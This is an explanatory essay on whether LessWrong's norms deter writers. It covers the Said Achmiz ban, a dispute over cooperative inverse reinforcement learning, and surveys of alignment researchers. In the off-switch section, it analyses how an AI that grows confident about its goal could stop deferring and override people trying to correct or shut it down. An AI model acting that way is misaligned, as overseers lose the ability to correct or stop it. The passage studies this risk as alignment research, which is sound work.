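Habryka says that authors can rarely ignore the questions in practice, because readers take silence for defeat and Achmiz encouraged them to do so. In 2020 Achmiz wrote that authors are always obliged to answer simple requests for definitions or examples, and that one who doesn't "should be interpreted as ignorant". He also wrote that "a request for clarification is neither an attack nor even a critique". In his view, if the post is sound, the author clarifies and the exchange ends.

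Davis accuses Habryka of quoting these remarks out of context. Later the same day, Achmiz explained that the author need not reply personally, since someone else could answer or link to an answer, or the author could deal with the question in later work. In 2023 he told people to "downvote and ignore" any comment of his that they thought was bad. But Davis also explains that Achmiz considers simple requests for definitions and examples productive, so this permission doesn't clearly cover the comments authors complained about.

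Davis also defends inferring ignorance from silence. Some authors stay silent because they are busy and others because they have no answer, so silence is some evidence of ignorance, and no rule can change that. But the evidence can be weak. Suppose 80% of authors could answer a question, 60% of those do, and the rest are too busy. Authors who can't answer never reply. About 62% of the silent authors could then have answered, so a reader should trust a silent author somewhat less than before, but would be wrong to assume ignorance. If questions arrive so fast that only 20% of the authors who could answer do, the figure rises to 76%, which makes silence even weaker evidence.

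The moderators had told Achmiz that LessWrong imposes no general duty to reply, but Habryka says most people never saw the thread where they said this. A newcomer sees only an unanswered question with a positive score. Arnold was more optimistic about ignoring Achmiz. In 2023 he advised people to downvote Achmiz strongly, say they wouldn't engage, and move on.

Authors could also bar Achmiz from their posts, and eight users had done so. Davis thinks this made a site-wide ban unnecessary. Habryka replies that Achmiz undermined this option by calling for authors who used it to face censure. Achmiz says he only argued for his views and never called for censure. Davis reviewed the disputed comments and found them all reasonable, including a notice that Achmiz could no longer reply in a discussion he had already joined.

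Author-level bans protect established writers but not newcomers, who lack the karma to use them on front-page posts. Achmiz suggested remedies without this flaw, including separate sections with different expectations of rigour and a button that lets readers hide a user's comments from their own view. A moderator objected to the button, comparing it to ignoring someone in a group conversation while everyone else is still talking to them.

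### Who stayed away

*Killing Socrates* is the fullest argument that such critics drive authors out. Sabien imagines an Athenian who believes the city depends on people who build its institutions, and that they will build only if it earns them more credit than criticism. In his view, Socrates gained status by questioning other people's claims, without defending any of his own or doing any of the building. He accepts that one Socrates helps keep people in the city honest, but thinks that if many young people copy him, the builders will get more criticism than they will put up with. The most sensitive builders leave first, which raises the proportion of critics, makes building less rewarding for those who remain, and drives more of them out.

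Sabien's main evidence is a comment by Vaniver, a LessWrong moderator. When the site had little new material, Vaniver asked authors what it would take for them to write more. They said they weren't writing more because "putting up with harsh comments is a huge drawback". The commenter they complained about most often wrote no posts himself. Vaniver didn't say how many authors he asked or list his questions, so this is an informal report from someone who knew the people involved. It is still useful because he asked people who had stopped writing, and a survey of active users would miss them.

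Sabien told Achmiz that he had kept one essay off LessWrong "because of you, specifically". He published it elsewhere, but LessWrong's readers were less likely to see it or discuss it together. An anonymous EA Forum user with over 2,500 karma reposted Sabien's essay there in April 2023 and reported having more or less stopped posting on both forums for exactly the reasons it gives.

Arnold could remember seven complaints about Achmiz from users who had more than 2,000 karma and were not on the moderation team. One named him as the reason for leaving, and three or four said he was typical of a pattern that made them participate less. Outsiders cannot check private complaints, and Davis found reason to doubt another moderator's account of them. In June 2025, Habryka had said that Achmiz discouraged five named authors, including Habryka himself, and "dozens of others". Davis asked one of the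 five, the blogger Scott Alexander, who said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and could not recall any personal experience with him. Habryka replied that he and Alexander had discussed Achmiz around 2019. Alexander did not remember this but said he basically trusted Habryka. Another of the five, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his bad impression of Achmiz "flipped entirely to become positive" once Achmiz said he was disagreeable on purpose.

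Davis concludes that Sabien is the only unambiguous public example of a top author who stayed away because of Achmiz. Others disliked Achmiz's comments but didn't leave over them. Elizabeth van Nostrand, who wrote a dozen posts that moderators selected as especially good, thought LessWrong would be better without him. Lukas Gloor called Achmiz's way of asking questions one of the most off-putting things about the site, but a year later he remembered a couple of Achmiz's comments that he liked and none that bothered him. Another user named Achmiz as one of three people who made the site worse for them, but opposed banning anyone for causing discomfort.

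Habryka says he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments himself. Davis finds this strange, since one would expect authors to complain if someone were driving them away. Habryka's position also leaves his own judgement as the main evidence, and he had been arguing with Achmiz for years.

Under the ban post, one former reader recalled being afraid of Achmiz years earlier and attributed "maybe 1/8" of the decision to drift away to him. Most of the rest was the effort of learning the site's concepts, and the reader was now more likely to try again. A member of Sabien's online circle had encouraged the reader to tell the story, and reported also offering $5 to anyone who would post disagreement with the ban. One account can't show how common the experience was, but it describes a person whom the forum's archive would otherwise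 have missed. It also suggests that fear of a critic may be only a small part of why someone leaves.

Another user, commenting on the 2023 dispute, said they sometimes avoided posting because there was no way to resolve a discussion that had gone bad, not because of criticism. They said they would take part ten times as much if moderators were willing to judge who was arguing unfairly.

Most of this evidence concerns essays on teaching, reasoning and how to hold a discussion, and none of the threads described above was about a technical alignment result. The closest link to alignment research is Yudkowsky, a leading alignment writer. Authors gained their moderation powers in 2018. In the discussion under his announcement that year, *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, Habryka acknowledged that Yudkowsky would only republish work on LessWrong if he could delete comments, and that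 this was "definitely a big consideration". Habryka did not tie the request to Achmiz.

### Do softer norms silence critics?

Davis thinks critics are the ones at risk of being silenced. He once spent months on a post whose conclusion readers misunderstood, and emailed Achmiz for help. Achmiz found the first rewrite confusing and kept objecting to an analogy that Davis loved. Davis cut the analogy, which made the passage duller but clearer. Someone more anxious to please would have let him keep it. The exchange is a good example of filtering, but it happened privately, between friends, at Davis's request. Habryka accepts that unequal effort is harmless where people trust each other.

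Wei Dai, another long-standing user, argued under the ban post that criticism is already a thankless job. When a critic refutes an ordinary post, readers soon forget both the post and the comment, but a mistaken critic's embarrassing comment stays under a post that remains popular. Asking a quick question is a sensible way to limit that risk. If moderators discourage quick questions, Wei Dai wrote, "you'll just get less criticism not better criticism". Readers can learn even from a lazy objection that somebody looked at the post and found nothing worse, and they can see from the reply how the author handles possible flaws.

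Habryka disagreed. He writes a lot of criticism himself, and says he and other critics are more willing to comment when they can avoid threads like the ones he described. He also thinks LessWrong rewards good criticism well. The second most upvoted post in its history was a reply to Yudkowsky, and on the day of the discussion the homepage showed a critical comment with more karma than the post it criticised. But Wei Dai had already granted that Yudkowsky's posts would always attract critics, because critics can gain status by replying to him. He was worried about average posts, where critics have little status to gain. The homepage comment is better evidence for Habryka's view, but it is only one example.

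Other users described how the ban would affect them. One expected to change little, except to make fewer marginal criticisms that might be wrong and downvote instead. Another said that Achmiz had spoken for a larger, quieter group, and that anyone who disagreed too hard now knew they might become the next example. A third called the ban a critical step backwards and said they were quitting the site for good. Several people begged this user to stay, including supporters of the ban, who said the user's criticism had the virtues of Achmiz's without the faults. The ban may therefore have driven away a critic whom some of its supporters wanted to keep, although Habryka had invited people who left in protest to do so loudly.

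The reasons Habryka gave for the ban could also make careful critics nervous. He holds commenters partly responsible for the hidden judgements that many readers find in their words, and says that moderators must be able to police the "vibe" of a comment without always explaining exactly what is wrong with it. Davis asks what a critic should do if they suspect that an author has no examples. Asking for some may look like a veiled insult, but accusing the author of bluffing is ruder and may be unfair. When Davis did speak bluntly, calling certain complaints "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that such language could get him banned in other threads. Habryka's position is consistent if he wants less contempt, open or hidden, but someone with an honest question still cannot easily know how it will sound to a moderator.

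The moderators had disagreed about a milder version of this problem. When Wei Dai argued that authors would use their powers to silence their most effective critics, Habryka answered that a barred critic could write a separate post. A separate post preserves the objection, but readers of the original may never see it. Another moderator worried more about losing criticism, but thought that authors would contribute less if they had to ask for help with every unpleasant person.

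After the ban, a user posted the question "Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?" Habryka removed it from the public listings and turned it into a comment under his own post because he didn't want to argue the case again. Davis considers this suppression of dissent because Habryka had promised that users could post their disagreement. Davis's own critique appeared on LessWrong and gained at least 70 karma, so users could still criticize the decision at length.

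Vaniver, who supported the ban weakly and with regret, had never minded Achmiz's comments. But he saw his thick skin as a fact about himself, like height, and thought that moderators had to look out for people without one. Davis replied that people can train themselves to take criticism, and that a site devoted to reasoning should not favour those who haven't. The complaints from Sabien and van Nostrand, who both wrote posts that the site's moderators singled out for their quality, suggest that some people with good ideas find hostile questions hard to endure, which weakens Davis's argument.

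### What posting figures could show

If Habryka is right, LessWrong should get more posts after August 2025, especially from people who had stayed away, without losing serious criticism. Wei Dai's view implies fewer critical comments, particularly on ordinary posts. Monthly totals would be a poor test of either prediction. Achmiz commented so much that his absence alone would lower the number of comments. The argument about the ban temporarily raised that number, and at least one regular critic announced their departure in protest. The field was also growing, and Sabien had warned that newcomers worried about AI could slow the loss of authors without reversing it, so total posts could grow while experienced writers kept leaving.

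The effect of one commenter may also be too small to see in the totals. Davis admits that he would probably have taken a while to notice if Achmiz had drifted away.

Narrower comparisons would be more informative. One could check whether authors who had long exchanges with Achmiz before the ban posted more afterwards than similar authors without such exchanges. The eight users who had already barred him are a natural comparison group, since the ban changed little under their posts, but eight people are too few for a firm conclusion. The three-month limit in 2023 offers a second test, although the dispute with Sabien also affected activity in those months.

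One could test Wei Dai's prediction by counting how often users other than Achmiz asked for a definition or an example before and after the ban. If they asked more often after it, they had taken over his role. If they asked less often, some may have been discouraged, or authors may have begun to supply examples without being asked. One would have to read the posts to tell which.

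## An academic who stayed away: the dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Comparing posts from before and after a ban only shows changes among people who post. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies AI safety at MIT, says he never has. He and Habryka argued on Twitter for several days about why academically trained researchers avoid LessWrong. The argument probably took place in 2025, since one participant placed it about two years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, and Hadfield-Menell said he was describing events from a decade earlier.

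Hadfield-Menell's main example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which he developed as a graduate student with Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and others. He says people from LessWrong attacked CIRL as a failed solution to alignment, when he had offered it as a way to state alignment problems precisely. Whether he is right depends partly on the mathematics.

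### A goal that only the person knows

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine works out which behaviour earns the most of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward behind it, usually on the assumption that the person is simply pursuing the goal as well as possible.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turns this into a game between a human and a robot with identical payoffs. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, but both players know how likely each possible value was at the start. At every step they see each other's actions and both receive the reward

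r = R(s, h, m; θ)

where s is the state of the world, h is the human's action and m is the robot's. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although nobody has written either into their objectives.

Suppose a woman wants her glasses on the high shelf and her plates on the low one. If she were working alone, she would put away whatever was nearest. But if a robot is going to finish the job, she may do better to start with one glass and one plate to show it where each goes, even if she has to cross the kitchen twice. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, notes that a person may accept a lower reward to inform the robot in this way. It also notes that teaching a robot optimally may be harder than doing the task well, because the teacher has to think about how the robot learns.

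The definition describes ideal cooperation under these assumptions but doesn't explain how to build a machine that shares a person's reward.

### The off switch in numbers

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote, considers a robot that could prevent people from switching it off. The robot moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off, or let the human decide. In the version in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), switching off is worth 0. The human knows what the action is worth, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is.

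Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Letting the person decide is best because she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20. If U is the value of the action, deferring to someone who always chooses correctly is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never lower than the value of acting or switching off.

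*The Off-Switch Game* derives the robot's incentive to defer from the assumptions that the human is somewhat rational and that the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. To show why both matter, the table assumes that the human makes the wrong decision equally often for every kind of action. It shows how often she can be wrong before the robot would do better without her.

| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Highest error rate at which deferring still pays |
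|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 60% confident should defer even to a rather poor judge, but one that is 99% confident should defer only to someone who is almost never wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result for a model in which the human first communicates a preference to the robot. In that model, the robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is still uncertain.

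### When the machine has nothing left to learn

The main technical objection to relying on this result is that the uncertainty may not last. As a capable machine learns more about what people want, it will have less reason to defer to them. Critics at LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned all it can about the goal, it learns nothing new from the person's decision, so it no longer has this reason to wait for one.

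The machine doesn't have to be certain to disobey. Suppose it has taken into account that the person will say no and still puts the chance that the action is good at 90%. It then calculates that acting is worth 7 and obeying is worth 0. This would do no harm if the machine had learned the right goal, but if its designers left that goal out of the possibilities it considers, it could become confident in a wrong one and override the people trying to correct it.

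Hadfield-Menell says he accepts that this objection follows from its premises. He recalls telling Yudkowsky that under Yudkowsky's assumptions the alignment problem probably could not be solved. He therefore thinks researchers should question the assumption that advanced AI will be perfectly rational and fully informed about its own goal, and that anyone who proposes an alignment method should be able to explain how it keeps the machine appropriately uncertain. The two sides largely agree about what happens once the machine is no longer uncertain, but disagree about whether it must reach that point.

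### Ten years of the same argument

Hadfield-Menell calls CIRL a language for precisely describing a class of alignment problems that are probably solvable. He was happy for people to call its assumptions unrealistic. The strongest claim he could find in *The Off-Switch Game* was that an appropriate level of uncertainty about objectives "leads to safer designs". For ten years, he says, people from LessWrong sought him out at his lab, workshops and conferences to persuade him that CIRL did not solve alignment, though he had never believed it did. He thinks he was a stand-in for Russell, who was busier and harder to reach. People often accepted his point in the end, but he found it hard to make the conversations less adversarial.

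He never posted his side on the forum. When people asked why, he pointed to a comment Yudkowsky had left on a post by another researcher, Jan Kulveit. It began, "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Kulveit said the comment's Alignment Forum score had been only 1 before the Twitter argument drew attention to it, which meant experienced users had voted it down. Some members evidently disliked the tone too. But an outsider deciding whether to post may well give more weight to who wrote such a comment than to its score.

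Hadfield-Menell had other reasons for staying away. He said he was mostly indifferent to the forum because its readers weren't his target audience, and he thinks the quality of its research is very uneven. Some academics judge the forum more harshly. Transformer quotes Krueger's warning on LessWrong that unsupported claims there lead some established researchers to place its users at "the peak of 'mount stupid'", where people know little but are very confident. Academics who believe that will stay away even if the comments are polite.

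Hadfield-Menell had begun the Twitter argument with a different story, about an economist who published a paper on alignment and then wrote about it on LessWrong. The paper argued that a certain result would follow if certain assumptions held, which could have suggested that alignment was easier than Yudkowsky thought. By Hadfield-Menell's account, the commenters could only reply that the assumptions were false. The economist asked him what the point of engaging was and, as far as he knows, never worked on alignment again. Hadfield-Menell would not name the economist or link to the post, so nobody can check the story, and Habryka guessed that it was largely misleading. It is therefore weak evidence, although a researcher leaving the field would be a more serious loss than anything Hadfield-Menell describes in his own case.

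His complaint about CIRL has better support. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, also kept having to correct strange misreadings of CIRL by fans of LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and went to work at Berkeley in 2017 partly for that reason. Critch says that if an author writes that something might help with AI safety, commenters reliably object that it isn't sufficient, and usually nobody points out that the author never said it was. In response, Critch begins every post with a disclaimer. Critch also thinks LessWrong has improved considerably since GPT-4 came out, partly because readers can now vote on agreement separately.

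### Habryka's reply

Habryka denied that LessWrong had dismissed CIRL. He said the site had over 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it, and that at least five researchers had worked on it full time for many years. He had read the original paper more than five times and spent over 50 hours on the subject. He wished LessWrong had engaged with it less, because he thought it had taken too much time from some of the field's best people.

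He also argued that the critics were mostly answering Russell, who had a far larger audience and had promoted CIRL as the framework for developing AI. As an example, Habryka quoted a claim by Russell or his colleagues that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. On its own, that claim is stronger than the result in *The Off-Switch Game*, which also requires the human to be reasonably rational. In the table above, a robot that is 90% confident is still uncertain, but it does better by acting alone if the person errs more than 18% of the time, so critics were right to object to the stronger claim.

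Hadfield-Menell thought people who came to argue with him should have read what he wrote. In his field, he said, reviewers usually assess papers without knowing the authors' names, and he wanted the same treatment from LessWrong. Habryka said he would judge an idea on everything its authors had said about it, as academics also do. He compared CIRL to a paper about a self-driving algorithm accompanied by a blog post urging people to put it in real cars. Hadfield-Menell answered that readers should then criticise the blog post. That division is sensible and would have spared him many conversations, but readers can't easily tell that two co-authors see their work differently if neither says so in public.

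Habryka searched LessWrong for a few minutes and found no comment by Hadfield-Menell. He thought a medium-sized post explaining the intended use of CIRL would have been well received. Late in the argument, he wrote a long message conceding that people had engaged little with this use, which he found sad, and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake. He had just learned something new about the off-switch paper by discussing it with another researcher. Hadfield-Menell objected to the message's first point, about how academics behave, and refused to read the rest.

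### Chan's evidence for both sides

Lawrence Chan did a PhD at Russell's centre and later joined the evaluation organisation METR. He confirmed that Hadfield-Menell had explained the purpose of CIRL to him several times, starting in about 2017, and to others who spent time on LessWrong. Rohin Shah, a colleague at the centre, had also written in a series of posts on value learning that CIRL "is not meant to be a blueprint for a value-aligned AI system", so Habryka was wrong to say that this explanation appeared almost nowhere. Chan thought that LessWrong had engaged with CIRL a lot but not very well or charitably, and guessed that the typical commenter had not read the paper.

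Chan's memories support Habryka on another point. Hadfield-Menell said that other academics understood the idea easily, but Chan recalled that many people at the centre did not, and that outside peer reviewers understood it even less. Reviewers harshly criticised one paper about the framework because they mistook the framework for a proposed algorithm.

Some of the centre's own research may have encouraged the confusion. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, reduced the complexity of solving CIRL games by an exponential factor and applied their method to larger problems than before. Chan considers this paper closer to treating CIRL as an algorithm, though it might also count as theory. Someone who read it first could reasonably have taken CIRL for a method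 of building machines.

If Chan is right, LessWrong users made the same mistake as trained reviewers. The effect on an author may still differ, because an author gets a bad review once, from a few people, while Hadfield-Menell says he heard the same objection for a decade.

### What LessWrong lost

The 100 posts don't settle the dispute, because Hadfield-Menell was complaining about the quality of the attention. Nobody in the argument took a sample of the posts and recorded whether each author was discussing the paper or Russell's public claims, and whether they treated CIRL as a proposed solution. Hadfield-Menell did give one example that others can check, a 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey. He said a reader of Carey's introduction would assume that an earlier Hadfield-Menell paper had not considered robots with a mistaken model of what people want. The earlier paper did analyse such robots.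 Carey was responding to published research, so Russell's popular statements can't explain this example.

The critics could easily have been right about the strong claims and still have misjudged the paper. Uncertainty about goals does not by itself keep a machine open to correction. Publicising that fact helped filter out mistaken claims, but repeating it to an author who already agreed did not.

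CIRL reached the field through publications, so the forum's norms did not suppress it. But LessWrong readers missed Hadfield-Menell's own account of its purpose, and perhaps some applications. Chan estimated that about 25 hours spent using CIRL to analyse alignment proposals those readers already cared about could have improved the conversation substantially. Hadfield-Menell thinks he spent around 50 hours explaining the idea in person, so a post might have saved him time, but only if readers had accepted it, and he expected more of the same arguments. His absence may have affected other people too, since he says these experiences influence how much he cites LessWrong and whether he recommends it to his students.

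Kuran's model of hidden preferences fits his behaviour less well than the simple model, in which people don't post when they think it isn't worth the trouble. He told anyone who came to his office what he thought, and avoided only a place where he expected to waste his effort. A separate space for drafts would not have helped him, because his paper was already finished and published.

It's impossible to know how readers would have responded to a post by him. Michael Cohen, who did post his research, had designed an AI agent and proved that it would regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. He said in the same Twitter argument that nobody had been rude to him, but few people were interested. He suspected that this was partly because accepting his result would mean lowering their estimates of the risk from AI. Habryka thought the paper was just very dense. Kulveit, the target of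 Yudkowsky's dismissive comment, still posts on LessWrong. Neither case is strong evidence about what happens to people who are more easily put off.

Hadfield-Menell's decision to stay away left no trace in the forum's archive. A moderator who asked former authors why they had stopped writing, as Vaniver did before the Achmiz dispute, would have missed him because he had never started. His reasons became public only because he chose to have a tiring argument about them ten years later, and people with a grievance are more likely to do that than people who quietly went elsewhere. To find the others, a researcher would need a list from outside the forum, such as people who publish alignment papers at major conferences, and would have to ask those who never post on LessWrong why they don't. Some would probably mention the comments, and others might say it had never occurred to them to post there.

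## What alignment researchers and forum users say about staying silent

No one seems to have published a survey of conference authors about why they stay off LessWrong. Respondents to the existing surveys were recruited mainly through the forums, which is quick but tends to miss academics like Hadfield-Menell. These surveys are still useful evidence of what researchers privately think and why some forum readers don't write.

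### How well researchers know each other's opinions

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. The researchers rated how much they agreed with a series of statements, and later how much they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed. The two sets of answers should differ if members of a group misjudge what the others privately think. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports large differences on some subjects and almost none on another. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Capabilities research aims to make AI more powerful.

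| Subject | What respondents thought | What they predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Most promising research directions | Testing models and interpretability first, theory last | Much the same order |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most others expect it |
| Alignment and capabilities research | Compatible | Others think them incompatible |
| Making the field more multidisciplinary | Over 55% in favour | Others are lukewarm |
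| Importance of high intelligence | One useful quality among several | Others value it much more |

Respondents accurately predicted their colleagues' views on research directions, which suggests that few were hiding their own. If many researchers privately preferred theory but praised interpretability to please their funders, their colleagues should have underestimated the support for theory, and they didn't. But a preference for a research direction is hard to hide, because people's choice of work reveals it. The survey also grouped research agendas into a few broad categories, so it could not detect a common but unspoken doubt about a particular agenda.

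Respondents overestimated how closely their colleagues fit the field's stereotype. They expected them to have shorter timelines, more suspicion of capabilities work and more admiration for raw intelligence than they did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI. Opinions about timelines have probably changed a good deal since 2024, but the survey is still evidence that researchers could misjudge each other's views on a subject they discussed all the time.

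Such mistakes could easily keep people quiet. A researcher who wrongly believes that most colleagues disapprove of any work that might advance capabilities may not post an idea that most of them would welcome. But the survey had no questions about whether anyone had withheld an idea for this reason or whether respondents had ever stated their opinions in public, so it doesn't show that silence caused the mistakes.

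People can misjudge what others in their field believe even when nobody is hiding their views. Someone who expects AGI in three years has an urgent reason to write about it, while someone who expects it in fifteen may have nothing to announce. Readers would then see more short forecasts than long ones and overestimate how common short forecasts are. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also covers about 250 people active in effective altruism. They rated AI and other existential risks at 3.84 out of 5 for promise but predicted that the average would be 4.43. AE Studio thinks they were guessing from where the large funders put their money. Funders' choices are public, so respondents could have made this mistake even if everyone in the movement spoke frankly.

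AE Studio's comparison also has a sampling problem, because it set predictions about the whole community against the opinions of only those who answered. Suppose 60% of alignment researchers expected AGI within five years, but many of them were too busy for surveys, so only 40% of respondents expected it. Respondents who predicted that most of their colleagues expected AGI soon would be right about the community but look wrong in the results.

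One LessWrong user thought the sample was skewed. They had started the survey but gave up because it was much longer than advertised. They expected senior people to do the same, and thought many would not answer candidly for a little-known company. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and 75% had done it for more than a year. Its report also says that 18% described themselves as leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation, which suggests that the respondents weren't all beginners. But AE Studio promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent, and its donations on behalf of alignment researchers came to $3,720, enough for 93 people. The other quarter of the 125 respondents either did not meet its definition of a currently funded researcher or never chose a charity. AE Studio says that stricter inclusion rules did not change its main results,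 and it has published the anonymised data so that others can check.

The direction of each gap is more informative than its size. Suppose 55% of a community somewhat agree with a statement and everyone else somewhat disagrees. A well-informed member could reasonably answer that the community somewhat agrees. If everyone answered this way, predicted agreement would be 100% and actual agreement 55%, even though nobody was mistaken. This effect can't easily explain the result on timelines, where respondents leaned one way and predicted that their colleagues leaned the other. AE Studio suggests that a future survey should ask people to predict the full spread of opinion.

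Respondents could also write comments, which AE Studio summarised with a language model. Some described the field as small, insular and too strongly influenced by a few thought leaders. The survey did not publish their names, so it doesn't show whether they would have made the same criticisms on LessWrong.

### Too busy, too little reward or too afraid

The EA Forum's own staff ran a much larger survey in August 2023. *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* (Cheng, 2024) reports answers from 609 people. The published questions covered how people used the forum and whether it helped them, but not whether they were reluctant to post. People who had posted or commented were more likely to respond, so the analysts gave extra weight to quieter users. This corrects for quiet users being underrepresented, but it can't show what the quiet users who didn't respond would have said. They may have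 avoided the survey for the same reasons they avoid discussions.

About 13,700 people used the forum while logged in during the year to September 2023, and 4,400 of them commented at least once. The remaining users, roughly two thirds, can't all be counted as silenced, because most readers of any website are content to read.

Cheng also printed twelve randomly chosen written answers, which ChatGPT had reworded into a neutral style. One person valued the forum but had no time to write. Another had considered posting but felt they had nothing worthwhile to add, and hoped the quality of posts would stay high. That person may have been right, in which case high standards prevented a weak post, or they may equally have been too modest about a good idea. A third strongly disagreed with mainstream views and found the community welcoming. None of the twelve mentioned fear of criticism as a reason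 for not writing, though nobody had asked them about it.

The same answers show why someone might worry about their reputation. One respondent said the forum's most useful feature was other users' posting histories, especially when evaluating those users for grants. An author who expects a funder to read an argument years later has good reason to hesitate before posting it.

Posting histories can also help people. One respondent wrote a post to support a job application and didn't get the job, but another organisation read the post, invited them to apply and hired them. Across the survey, 6.8% of people who had posted said the forum had led to a job offer, compared with 2.6% of those who had neither posted nor commented. Posters were probably more involved in effective altruism to begin with, so the difference doesn't prove that posting gets people jobs. The chance of a job offer is also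 little incentive to someone who already has a good job elsewhere.

On 4 March 2024, forum user Stan Pinsent (2024) asked in *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?* what stopped people from posting and what might make it easier, and offered an anonymous form for answers. Four days later, in *This is why people are reluctant to write on the EA Forum*, Pinsent (2024) reported that all 20 responses gave a reason for being reluctant or unable to write, and that a minority suggested an improvement.

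The suggestions address different obstacles. One person said they would write "often and happily, instead of seldom and begrudgingly" if karma did not affect voting power, and thought equal votes would reduce groupthink. Another wanted small cash prizes that could partly compensate authors for their time. A third asked for anonymous discussions that took less time to follow. Someone else wanted a way for commenters to admit that they had read only part of a post, which would lower the stakes of commenting. The forum's Draft Amnesty, an event for posting unfinished work, addresses a similar worry among authors.

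When sorting the answers, Pinsent kept "lack of time" separate from "too time-consuming". Someone who lacks time may have a demanding job, whereas someone who finds posting too time-consuming may have several free hours but believe that readers expect a post that takes twenty. Calling posting too time-consuming is therefore partly a complaint about the critique norm, even if the person never mentions criticism.

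One user's public reply to Pinsent's question shows how lack of time and fear of criticism can combine. The user had several short drafts that each made one main point, but left them unfinished because they felt that dealing with every exception and rebuttal readers might raise would take ten times as long. They also found posting stressful every time and kept checking the comments and karma afterwards. On a questionnaire, this person could truthfully tick either "no time" or "fear of criticism". It would be hard to say which was the real cause, because expecting criticism made the work take so long.

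Will Howard, a developer on the forum, expected most answers to be about harsh criticism and argued that people should also consider the benefits of posting. He doubted that the forum could promise authors much less criticism, since people who want their ideas taken seriously have to accept objections. Larger rewards might therefore prompt at least as many posts as gentler comments would. This is consistent with the simple model of when a draft is worth posting. But a reward would do little to encourage someone who fears losing a grant over an unpopular opinion.

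One commenter on Pinsent's results pointed out that a pseudonym should usually protect an author from reputational damage, but that the author then gets no credit for a good post. A senior researcher may not need that credit, but a newcomer hoping a post will lead to a job needs it badly and may also have the most to lose from a bad reception.

Twenty answers can't establish which reason is most common. Even in a random sample, if 6 out of 20 people gave a reason, the true share among all users could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Pinsent's sample wasn't random, since respondents had read a post about reluctance and felt strongly enough to fill in a form, which probably made unhappy users more likely to answer. The answers are also biased against reporting fear, because it is more embarrassing to admit than being busy, even anonymously. Lack of time and excessive effort are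 clearly common complaints, and this evidence doesn't justify attributing most unwritten posts to fear.

Some readers also defended the high bar. Another commenter said it helped keep discussion productive and that people without time for a full post could use the forum's section for short remarks. The same person worried that the bar might make the forum prone to groupthink, but had no solution.

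### Private answers and public votes

In 2026 the organisation Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) gave a panel of 14 researchers 14 controversial statements about alignment. The researchers answered privately on an 11-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. CaML then put the same statements, plus one more, to EA Forum users, who cast 1,444 votes. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares the two groups' average answers.

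The forum displayed the votes under people's usernames. Howard explained this choice in a comment on *DIY debate week* (Tremlett and Howard, 2025), which introduced polls that any user could create. An early version had hidden the names, but the developers decided to show them because they expected people to take a public vote more seriously and to want to see the opinions of users they recognised. Howard thought this had worked. Anyone who wanted to vote secretly could open an anonymous account, but few people are likely to do that for a five-minute poll.

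CaML appears to have compared private opinion, from the panel, with public opinion, from the forum. It asked both groups whether the next dollar would do more good if it went to work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) than to work on x-risks (existential risks, such as human extinction). On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum −1.2. This difference might suggest self-censorship, with people supporting s-risk work in private but not daring to say so under their own names.

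Howie Lempel offered a much more ordinary explanation in a comment. Lempel counted about five panelists who mainly studied animal welfare or digital sentience, another who worked on astronomical suffering, and at least one more who was unusually concerned with suffering. That makes about half the panel, and nobody would say that half of core alignment researchers work on these subjects. CaML accepted the point.

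The makeup of a panel like this could explain the whole gap without anyone hiding an opinion. If the seven people Lempel had in mind averaged +4 and the other seven averaged −1.6, the panel would average +1.2, as CaML found, even though the other seven were slightly less favourable to s-risk work than the forum was. The panel's answers varied more on this question than on any other.

The two groups also saw different wording, because CaML added clarifications to the statements after the panel had answered, in response to the panel's feedback. Forum voters were told, for example, that the s-risk question was about where to spend the next dollar, not which problem mattered more. The clarified statements still confused some forum users. In the discussion below *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), one user declined to vote because their answers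 could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. Another changed a vote considerably after realising from a comment that they had misunderstood the question. Forum users, unlike the panellists, could read such comments before voting.

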